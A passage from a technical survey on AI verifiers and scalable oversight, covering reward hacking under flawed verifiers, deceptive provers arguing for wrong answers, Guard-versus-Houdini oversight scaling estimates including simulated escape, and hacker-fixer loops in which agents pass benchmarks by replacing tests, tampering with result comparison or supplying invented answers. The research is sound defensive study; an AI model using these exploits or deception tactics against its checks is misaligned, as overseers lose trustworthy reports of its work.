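The judge's labels were wrong by 0.32 on average and prevented only part of the collapse. This is relevant to systems like DeepSeek's, in which a model eventually supplies all the labels for retraining its own verifier. With true labels for a tenth of the programs, the final reward was 86% of what full testing achieved, although the true reward still fell well below its peak.

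Each row comes from a single run, and the damage from a flawed verifier varied a lot between repetitions in Arunkumar's experiments, so the exact figures may not replicate. The size of the errors found at each retraining, which the team had hoped would warn of exploitation, had almost no correlation with the gap between proxy and true reward (0.06, against a target of at least 0.5).

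## Small verifiers facing much stronger provers

Reddy M and Karmakar's learned verifier was too crude to be sound even with true labels. A developer who uses a small model to check a much larger one runs a similar risk. The arrangement is still attractive because small verifiers are cheap to run and no stronger model is available to check the most capable one.

### Why a weak verifier could hold

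Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Finding the prime factors of a very large number is hard, but anyone can confirm them by multiplying. Zhou and colleagues call this difference "verification asymmetry."

The verifier can also leave most of the work to the prover by asking for a source, a missing step or a test it can run, and then checking only what comes back. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes checks of this kind that work against any prover, however strong. Suppose a prover claims that a large matrix C is the product of matrices A and B. The verifier draws a random list r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less arithmetic than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong, the comparison exposes it at least half the time. The prover's skill makes no difference, because it has to commit to C before the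 verifier draws r. After five comparisons with fresh lists, a wrong C has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing them all.

Zhang and colleagues have a human verifier in mind, so their analysis allows for slips. Let q be the chance that a correctly executed check passes a false claim, c the chance that the verifier executes the check correctly, and a the chance that an honest prover answers adequately. After n checks,

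- a false claim survives with probability at most (1 − c(1 − q))^n
- a true claim survives with probability at least (ac)^n.

With q = 0.5, a = 0.99, c ≈ 0.991 and five checks, these come to 3.3% and 91%. A verifier that puts the same total effort into one direct multiplication would accept a false claim up to 6.2% of the time, because a long calculation gives it more chances to make a mistake. The values of a and c are assumed and no people were tested, so the example shows only that several small checks can beat one large check under some conditions.

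### Why it could fail

This guarantee needs a value of q that holds against every prover. Algebra supplies one for matrix products, but a language model reading an argument has no such value. Its errors come from its training, and a stronger prover may be able to predict them or learn them by trial. A prover could also give accurate answers in a form that is harder to check, which lowers c. Zhang and colleagues would therefore accept a model as the checker only if its chance of passing a false claim has a limit that holds for every prover strategy.

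Random checks also work poorly when the flaw is in one place. Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 100 requirements and breaks one of them. Checking one requirement at random finds the conflict 1% of the time. If the verifier executes each check correctly 90% of the time, it needs more than 300 passed checks to cut the chance of accepting the bad schedule to 5%, which is enough checks to go through the whole list three times. The matrix test avoids this because a single wrong number makes at least half of the random comparisons fail. A long written argument with one false step is more like the schedule, as in the obfuscated arguments problem in debate.

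A verifier can detect that one step does not follow from another without knowledge of the subject, but it cannot detect a false statement of fact if it has not learned the fact. The smallest verifiers in Kirchner's experiments appear to have been too weak to check anything useful.

### When the verdicts stop helping

In the test by Zhou's team that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-72B's rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the prover became stronger. If a prover is right 80% of the time and the verifier accepts every correct solution, a rejection rate of 0.68 leaves about 7% of the accepted solutions wrong. A rate of 0.17 leaves about 17% wrong, which is little better than the 20% with no verifier.

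A more capable verifier did not solve the problem. Zhou's team found that when the prover was strong, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B gave similarly small benefits. Selecting with either verifier raised accuracy by about 10 points at most. The verifiers helped weaker provers far more. On one set of fairly easy problems, using GPT-4o as the verifier narrowed the gap between a 9-billion-parameter and a 27-billion-parameter prover from 10.3 points to 2.5.

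In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) let the verifier question the prover. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five separate claims. The verifier then accepts, rejects, or challenges the least justified claim, for up to 12 turns. The team treats an answer as reliable if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

They used two sets of expert questions. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and Humanity's Last Exam is a broader and harder collection, from which they took 513 questions. Zhang and colleagues, the same three researchers, later broke down the results by whether the prover's first answer was right:

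| Questions | Prover | Verifier | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers minus accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | 66.9% | 14.9% | +42.4 points |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 54.2% | 4.4% | +34.8 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | 25.0% | 32.1% | −7.1 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.5% | 36.9% | +27.9 points |

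(The earlier paper gives a smaller difference of 32.0 points for the first pair, but in both papers the accepted answers were far more accurate than the rest.)

Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, was a useful check on the larger Sonnet 4.6 for GPQA questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted wrong answers slightly more often than correct ones. The 95% interval for the difference (correct minus wrong) runs from −13.9 to +0.1 points, so its verdicts may have been useless rather than misleading. Sedoc and colleagues think Haiku challenged the claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not assess at all.

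Gemini 3.1 Pro, in the last row, accepted an even larger share of wrong answers than Haiku did. Its results look much better because it recognised most of the correct answers, but 41% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

Noticing the collapse on Humanity's Last Exam requires an answer key, although Sedoc's team describes it as a warning that a developer could notice without one. The difference in the last column can't be calculated without knowing which answers are right, as the later paper acknowledges. Without a key, a developer would see only that Haiku accepted 31% of the answers on the harder questions, compared with 55% on GPQA, which could mean that Sonnet was wrong more often.

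### A prover told to defend wrong answers

In those runs, the prover defended the answer it judged correct. Zhang and colleagues also ran two tests with a deceptive prover on GPQA Diamond, again with Sonnet 4.6 facing Haiku 4.5. They gave Sonnet the correct answer and told it to argue for a wrong one. In the second test, they also told Sonnet that it faced a smaller verifier model and should keep up a convincing defence. They did not tell Haiku about either instruction.

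Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs (6.1%) in the first test and 18 of 198 (9.1%) in the second. The difference between the tests could easily be due to chance (p = 0.307). Rejecting more than 90% of deliberate attempts to fool it is a good result for a small model, and the most direct evidence in these studies that a weak verifier can resist a stronger prover.

Zhang and colleagues warn, however, that the two rates do not estimate q. A limit on q must hold for every false claim, after every possible exchange, against the best reply any prover could give, whereas the fool rates are averages over 198 questions for two fixed instructions. Haiku also ran no prescribed checks with known odds of exposing an error, and it chose when to stop.

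An adaptive prover would change its approach after each failure, but Sonnet could not learn across runs. Even without learning, a prover with a 9.1% chance of fooling the verifier on each independent attempt would succeed at least once in 20 attempts about 85% of the time.

The instructed deceiver may also have been a fairly weak attacker. On the 47 questions that Sonnet got wrong while answering honestly, Haiku accepted the wrong answer 14.9% of the time, a higher rate than in either deception test. The comparison is uncertain because it rests on only seven acceptances, and the questions that Sonnet gets wrong are probably hard for Haiku too. But if the pattern is real, a small verifier is more likely to accept an error that both models share than a lie about something it can check.

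### Predicting success from the gap in ability

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to express a verifier's chances as a function of how much stronger its opponent is. They model oversight as a game between a Guard, the verifier, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. They had many language models play both roles against one another and used the win rates to give each model an Elo rating for each role. The gap between the Guard's rating and the Houdini's rating gives the Guard's chance of winning, by the same formula as for Khan's debaters.

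Next, the team related these ratings to general ability, g, using scores from Chatbot Arena. It assumes that a model below some level g₁ is too weak to play the game at all, and that a model above a higher level g₂ has nothing left to gain. Between the two levels, the rating rises in a straight line:

- E(g) = E₁ if g is at most g₁
- E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g is between g₁ and g₂
- E(g) = E₂ if g is at least g₂.

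The slope α is the number of rating points in the game that a model gains for each point of general ability. For a verifier facing a stronger prover, the Houdini's slope matters most. Suppose the Guard is 200 points ahead when the two models have equal general ability. If the Houdini's slope is 1, a Houdini with 400 more points of general ability puts the Guard 200 points behind, and the Guard wins 24% of the time. If the slope is 0.25, the Guard is still 100 points ahead and wins 64% of the time. (On Chatbot Arena, a lead of 400 points means that people prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time.)

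The team measured how each player's rating changed with its general ability in four games. In debate, the judge's rating rose with its ability and the debaters' ratings stayed flat. In another game, the Houdini hid a flaw in a program and the Guard had to find it. The Houdini's rating rose steeply with its ability, while the Guard's barely changed. Stronger Houdinis won more often because the flaws they planted were more likely to work, not because they hid the flaws better, so this game is not evidence that a stronger prover exploits what its verifier overlooks.

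Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate the chance of overseeing a model 400 points stronger. They allowed for several smaller steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next checker. Every step has to succeed, so three steps with an 80% chance each would all succeed only 51% of the time. With the best number of steps for each game, the estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the social deduction game Mafia, 10.0% for the hidden flaws and 9.4% for a simulated escape from a company's control.

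The figure for debate is no better in practice than the others, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. All four estimates assume that the lines continue without levelling off, and the models were only prompted to deceive. These estimates are rough projections from simple games, but they suggest that a gap of this size is already too large for the methods tested.

### Hardening a verifier with a weaker model

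A developer can also have a weak model search for exploits and repair them before the verifier faces a strong prover. Two related projects tried this in 2026, testing whether a weak attacker can find the holes that a stronger one would use. Their verifiers are ordinary programs that run tests, time code or inspect files, so the results do not show that a small learned verifier can resist a strong prover.

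In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) assigned three roles to language models or, in some runs, to a reference solution. A hacker tries to pass the check without doing the task, a fixer changes the verifier to block the exploit, and a solver confirms that honest work still passes. The hacker then attacks the repaired verifier. The hacker was Google's small Gemini 3 Flash, but it had access to the verifier's code, which the later attackers did not.

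After hardening, the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro's attack success rate on KernelBench, a set of tasks about making code run faster on graphics chips, fell from 76% to 0%, and Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 61% to 0%. These tasks share one verifier, which the team attacked through a single task. On Terminal Bench, a more varied set of command-line tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell only from 39% to 17% across 77 tasks. When the attacker also received descriptions of publicly known exploits, its rate on Terminal Bench fell only from 50% to 39%.

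An overlapping team ran a harder test four months later. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, let the stronger attackers read the verifier's code too. The team first moved the grading into a separate environment that the attacker could not change, then ran up to 15 rounds of attack and repair with GPT-5.6-Luna, a weaker OpenAI model. These are the results when Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 attacked 102 Terminal Bench tasks, with three attempts per task:

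| Stage | Honest attempts that passed | Attacks that succeeded, code hidden | Attacks that succeeded, code visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original verifiers | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate grading only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| 2 rounds | 92.8% | 18.3% | 76.8% |
| 5 rounds | 91.8% | 13.1% | 72.9% |
| 10 rounds | 91.5% | 12.7% | 67.0% |
| 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

More computation kept lowering the attacker's success rate even though the weak model never changed, but the gains shrank quickly. When the attacker could read the code, each of the first two rounds cut its success rate by about 10 points, and each of the last five cut it by less than 1. After all 15 rounds, it still succeeded in 63.1% of its attempts.

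The same test helps explain the earlier 0% on KernelBench. In the new project, Opus 5 also failed every time on hardened KernelBench tasks when it could not see the code, but it succeeded in 81.1% of attempts when it could. The hardened programs still had holes, which the attackers had missed mainly because they did not know where to look. A prover in reinforcement learning doesn't see the code either, but it gets many more attempts than the three per task in these tests.

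Closing one hole often left others open. In one software task, the hacker first replaced the tests with its own. After the fixer protected the tests, the hacker interfered with the code that compared the results, and later it supplied invented answers for the known test cases. Opus 5 succeeded in all three attempts to exploit a version that the fixer had repaired only once, but failed in all three after the loop had closed each of these routes.

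Across the whole set of tasks, a single repair again worked less well than many. Zeng's team collected up to 15 successful attacks on each task and had the fixer respond to all of them at once, with the usual checks that honest work still passed. With the code visible, Opus 5's attacks succeeded 83.3% of the time after this single repair, compared with 63.1% after the full loop. Dropping the checks lowered the single-repair rate to 72.5%, but only 83.0% of honest attempts still passed.

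Access to the code mattered more than the amount of computation. When the weak hacker worked without the code for the entire loop, Opus 5 still succeeded 91.2% of the time with the code visible, barely less than the 96.1% before any repairs. This fits the case for a weak checker, since a defender can make up for lower ability with information the attacker lacks, though this works less well once the attacker has the same information.

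Zeng and colleagues used another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to judge whether each success was a genuine exploit. Sol was also one of the attackers, so it judged its own attempts in part of the study. The team did not train the attackers against the hardened programs, leaving that test for future work.

Applying the method to a learned verifier would be harder. A fixer can find a faulty line in a program and rewrite it, but a learned verifier's mistakes are spread across its parameters, and retraining it to remove one exploit may bring back another. The closest equivalent to reading the code would be giving a weak attacker the verifier's gradients, which the attackers in Kirchner's experiments did not have.

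## How many correct solutions a stricter verifier rejects

When Zeng's team let its fixer ignore honest attempts, the repaired programs blocked more attacks but also more honest attempts. A developer can make almost any verifier harder to fool by having it reject more attempts of every kind.

### Moving the threshold

A verifier that returns a score needs a threshold, the lowest score that counts as acceptance. Suppose that correct solutions score 2 on average and wrong ones 0, and that both groups spread around their averages in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold then sets both error rates:

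| Threshold | Correct solutions rejected | Wrong solutions accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 50% | 0.48 |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 0.68 |
| 2 | 50% | 2% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 84% | 0.1% | 0.16 |

The last column is the index J from the discussion of random errors, which is 1 minus both error rates.

Moving from one threshold in the table to another lowers one error rate but raises the other. Lowering both requires a verifier that separates correct and incorrect solutions better. If their average scores were 3 points apart instead of 2, a threshold halfway between them would make each error rate 7% instead of 16%.

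Long searches depend on how the verifier performs at the lowest false-positive rates in the table. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that the accuracy a developer can reach by selecting solutions with an imperfect verifier is limited by how many correct solutions the verifier still accepts as its false-positive rate approaches zero. Measurements from small searches cannot predict how many it will accept.

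### Eight checks that must all accept

A developer can also make verification stricter by repeating the check and accepting a solution only if every check accepts it. MiniMax's minimum score applies the same idea to graded marks. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct proofs and 20% of wrong ones, and its errors are independent across checks. The probability that eight checks all accept a proof is 0.9⁸, or 43%, if the proof is correct and 0.2⁸, or about 1 in 390,000, if it is wrong.

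Now suppose that 5% of the wrong proofs contain a flaw that all eight checks miss. If a single check still accepts 20% of all wrong proofs, it accepts about 16% of the others. Eight checks together reject nearly all of those others but none of the 5%. Each further check would reject another tenth of the remaining correct proofs and almost no wrong ones.

| Rule | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted, independent errors | Wrong proofs accepted, 5% with a shared flaw |
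|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| At least six of eight | 96% | 0.1% | 5% |
| All eight | 43% | 0.0003% | 5% |

In this example, requiring unanimity barely helps. It helps more when flaws are hard but not impossible to catch. If each check has only a 20% chance of catching a flaw, a six-of-eight rule accepts the flawed proof 80% of the time, and a unanimous rule accepts it 17% of the time.

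Requiring unanimity also increases the reward for cheating relative to writing a correct proof. A proof with the shared flaw always earns the reward, while a correct proof earns it 43% of the time, down from 90% with a single check. A prover able to write either would therefore earn more than twice as much from the flawed one. In the earlier example, where a prover is right on 20 problems in 100 and learns to get half of its wrong solutions accepted, 69% of the accepted solutions were wrong. If half of the wrong solutions still passed all eight checks, that figure would rise to 82%, because fewer correct solutions would pass.

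Using different models for the checks helps only if the models miss different flaws. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine leading judge models were so correlated that the panel was worth about two independent votes.

### A verifier that learned to reject

*AdvancedMathBench* shows that a stricter verifier rejects more correct proofs, and it gives a way to recover some of them. Its verifier started from Intern-S2-Preview-35B, an open model that accepted too many wrong proofs. For training examples, the researchers picked proofs on which repeated verdicts disagreed, and mathematicians marked about 2,000 proofs in all. Many such proofs are plausible but wrong, so most of the marks were negative, and training on them pushed the verifier towards rejecting everything.

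To balance the data, the researchers had the original provers repair their wrong proofs, following the mathematicians' corrections. Two strong models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5, checked the repairs, and about 1,200 that passed became examples of correct proofs. At the end, the researchers added the eight-check rule. They tested each stage on 94 proofs that the verifier had not trained on:

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | J |
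|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.1% | 51.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained on verdicts only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 0.38 |
| With the extra hard proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 0.37 |
| With repaired proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 0.58 |
| With eight checks | 79.4% | 85.0% | 0.64 |

The hard proofs made the verifier stricter but not better. It rejected 7.7 points more of the invalid proofs and 9.3 points more of the valid ones, so J fell. The repaired proofs more than reversed this drop, although the verifier then rejected 2.8 points fewer of the invalid proofs. This may be because a repaired proof keeps the style and approach of the wrong original, so the error is almost the only difference the verifier can use to tell them apart.

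The repairs also carry a risk, because models certified them and can miss flaws. On the same 94 proofs, GPT-5.5 accepted 20% of the invalid ones and DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepted 24%. If both models miss a flaw, the flawed proof enters the training data as an example of a correct one.

The last row was measured, and it shows that the checks share errors. If their errors were independent, a check that accepts 81.4% of valid proofs would accept only 19% of them eight times in a row, but the verifier still accepted 79.4%. Shared errors also limited the gain in soundness. A single check accepted 23% of the invalid proofs and all eight checks accepted 15%, so about two-thirds of the invalid proofs that passed one check passed all eight. The figures are rough because they come from only 94 proofs, and none of those proofs was written to fool the verifier.

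On the same study's full set of 888 proofs, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid ones, 94 of them because it was too strict. It treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations and harmless notation as real errors. The untrained Intern model rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones, while GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid ones.

On 31 doctoral-level problems, models that wrote more correct proofs tended to be stricter graders. They rejected more of the invalid proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78 across 11 models) but also tended to accept fewer of the valid proofs (−0.49). A developer who upgrades to a stronger verifier may therefore find that it rejects more correct solutions.

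### Which error costs more in training

Two verifiers can have a similar J but make opposite kinds of errors. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones, for a J of 0.59. The language model tested on MATH-500 accepted 33.6% of wrong solutions and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, for a J of 0.50. If a prover is right 20% of the time, 12% of the answers the first verifier accepts are wrong, compared with 62% for the second. The 12% may be too low, since Gupta and Joshi note that the wrong answers in the AceMath test were synthetic corruptions, which may be easier to spot than a prover's own mistakes.

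When a verifier only filters training data, false positives are clearly worse than false negatives. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, had a 4-billion-parameter model write programs, kept the ones a filter accepted, and retrained the model on them. They then corrupted the filter while holding the number of accepted programs constant. Hiding three-quarters of the correct programs changed accuracy on new problems by −0.03 points, indistinguishable from zero. Replacing a quarter of the accepted programs with wrong ones lowered accuracy by 1.58 points.

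False negatives did no harm in that experiment because the model had already written enough programs to replace the rejected ones. In practice, a filter that accepts 43% of correct solutions instead of 90% needs about twice as many attempts to collect the same number, and a hard problem with only one or two correct attempts may be left with no accepted solutions.

The result changed when the same team used the verifier's verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning. A false negative then pushes the prover away from a correct solution, as well as withholding a good example. The team compared a verifier that rejected a quarter of the correct programs with one that accepted a quarter of the wrong ones, so J was the same for both. With an exact verifier, 48.8% of the groups of solutions gave no training signal because every solution in the group had the same reward. False negatives cut that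 share to 14.1%, mostly by creating spurious differences between correct solutions, and false positives cut it to 36.7%. By the exact tests, the prover trained with false negatives averaged 0.608 on its own training solutions, compared with 0.696 for the one trained with an exact verifier. On new problems it scored 1.9 points below the prover trained with false positives, but that difference could be due to chance.

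Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, found the reverse. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and flipped the verifier's verdicts at random. At J = 0.3, the model solved 16.0% of new problems when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when all were false positives. It had solved 12.8% before training and reached 20.8% after training with an exact verifier.

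Their theory suggests how both results can be right. With p, t and f as before, let q = pt + (1 − p)f be the share of all solutions that the verifier accepts. For large groups, the average advantage of a correct solution minus that of a wrong one is

J / √(q(1 − q)).

The denominator is the standard deviation of the rewards, and it depends on the kind of error. These are the values at J = 0.3:

| Share of solutions that are correct | Only false negatives (70%) | Only false positives (70%) | Exact verifier |
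|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.76 | 0.68 | 3.33 |
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 0.68 | 1.76 | 3.33 |

For any J above zero, false positives weaken the signal more than false negatives do when the prover is right less than half the time, and the reverse is true when it is right more than half the time. A weak prover produces few correct solutions, so an acceptance is informative unless the verifier also accepts most of the wrong ones. With a strong prover, a rejection is more informative than an acceptance, but false negatives make it less informative.

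Rad's model was right less than a quarter of the time, while the prover in the other experiment was right on about 70% of its training solutions. Arunkumar and colleagues mention a third experiment, by Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2026), in which false negatives did more harm on GSM8K, a problem set that current models mostly solve. Rad and colleagues calculate that late in training, wrong solutions disappear faster with only false positives than with only false negatives, but they still recommend particular caution about false positives.

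*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) fits the formula less well. A 10% false-positive rate lowered a small model's average score from 48.4 to 46.8, and a 10% false-negative rate lowered it to 47.8. The formula predicts almost no difference between the two for a model that is right about half the time, though the model was probably weaker early in training.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a prover learned less from a 4-billion-parameter verifier than from a 30-billion-parameter one, even though the smaller verifier recognised slightly more of the correct programs. A larger share of the programs the smaller verifier accepted were wrong, but because there was only one training run with each verifier, the paper does not conclude that accepting wrong programs is intrinsically worse than rejecting correct ones.

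A developer who knows both error rates can partly correct for them. Subtracting f from the reward and dividing by J gives a reward that averages 1 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones. The usual group normalisation would cancel this correction, so *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) also corrects the normalisation. It reports gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested such corrections against false positives that a prover can exploit.

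These comparisons all concern errors that the prover cannot steer, but even a repeatable false positive does not always grow into an exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) is the study of flawed programming tests from Gupta and Joshi's survey, in which accuracy on new problems barely changed. In 8.82% of attempts, training rewarded a program that stricter tests would reject, and nearly half of these programs were actually wrong. The share of such attempts stayed the same in most runs, even when training lasted twice as long.

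### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

Researchers on image classifiers have argued for years over whether a hardened model must do worse on ordinary inputs. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) constructs a case in which it must. Each input has one strong feature that indicates the right class 95% of the time, and thousands of weak features that each lean very slightly towards the right class. Summing 10,000 weak features, each with mean 0.03 and standard deviation 1, gives the right class 99.9% of the time.

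An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 makes all the weak ones lean toward the wrong label, and the same sum is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The shift barely changes the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack. Any classifier that does much better on ordinary inputs has to rely on the weak features, which the attacker can reverse. The paper proves that a classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs in this setting cannot exceed 19% under attack.

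TRADES, a training method that Zhang, Yu and colleagues published in 2019, lets developers choose how much ordinary accuracy to give up for robustness. It divides a classifier's error under attack into errors on inputs it gets wrong even without an attack and errors on inputs it gets right but an attacker can push across a class boundary. Training penalises both kinds of error, and a weight on the second kind controls the trade-off, much as a threshold does for a verifier.

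Later work disputed that real images force this choice. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that images of different classes in standard collections differ by more than the changes an attacker was allowed to make, so a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, added 500,000 images labelled by a classifier to the training set and improved accuracy both with and without an attack.

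The RobustBench figures support the case for more data. On unaltered images, Madry's model is 7.6 points less accurate than the undefended network on the list, while the 2024 leader, which trained on far more images, is only 1.1 points less accurate. The leader's gap would probably be larger against an undefended network of the same size trained on the same data.

A learned verifier may also rely on weak features, such as tidy formatting or a confident tone, that correlate with correctness until a prover learns to imitate them. Hardening stops the verifier from relying on these cues, and it may then reject correct solutions that it had accepted for poor reasons. The classifier results suggest that more data and a more capable model can reduce this loss. The repaired proofs in *AdvancedMathBench* may be an example of the right kind of data.

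### Guarantees when solutions adapt to the verifier

Most guarantees in machine learning assume that new examples resemble the training data, and a prover that responds to the verifier breaks that assumption. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) does not rely on it. The verifier reads an arbitrary sequence of solutions, each of which may depend on the verifier's earlier verdicts. For each solution, it identifies the first wrong step or judges every step correct, and an expert then reveals the correct verdict. The paper bounds the number of mistakes the verifier makes over any such sequence.

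The developer limits how many soundness mistakes the verifier may make, meaning how many wrong steps it may accept, and the verifier tries to make as few mistakes overall as possible within that limit. A limit of zero can lead to many wrong rejections. Suppose exactly one of a thousand kinds of step is wrong, but the verifier does not know which. If it must never accept a wrong step, it has to reject each kind the first time it appears, so it may reject up to 999 correct steps. If it may make one soundness mistake, it can accept everything until the wrong kind appears, and then it knows which kind to reject. Balcan and colleagues prove that in some settings, allowing one more soundness mistake can prevent arbitrarily many wrong rejections. They also define a measure of a verifier class's complexity that gives the best achievable trade-off exactly.

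They still favour a low limit on false positives, because a generator can retry after a wrong rejection, whereas accepting a wrong step corrupts everything after it. Suppose a generator writes a correct next step 10% of the time, a solution takes 20 steps, and the generator retries each step until the verifier accepts it. With a verifier that accepts every correct step and 1% of wrong ones, the whole solution is correct 18% of the time. With one that accepts only half of the correct steps but 0.1% of wrong ones, the solution is correct 70% of the time but takes about twice as many attempts.

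The verifier's soundness error also depends on which solutions it trains on. If it learns only from exchanges between the generator and an expert verifier, the error can be larger by a factor that grows with the complexity of the verifier class. The proof uses a generator that responds to a wrong rejection by writing a faulty step that almost never occurs in the expert's exchanges. A verifier trained on how the generator responds to the verifier's own verdicts is trained on that step and learns to reject it.

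These guarantees require conditions that the systems in earlier sections do not meet. The verifier must be able to represent the rule that determines the correct verdicts, each step must be checkable from the problem and the previous steps, and the expert's corrections must be right. When a verifier guides a generator, a small, complete set of correct solutions to each problem can replace the expert during training, but such sets are rarely available in research mathematics or open-ended writing.
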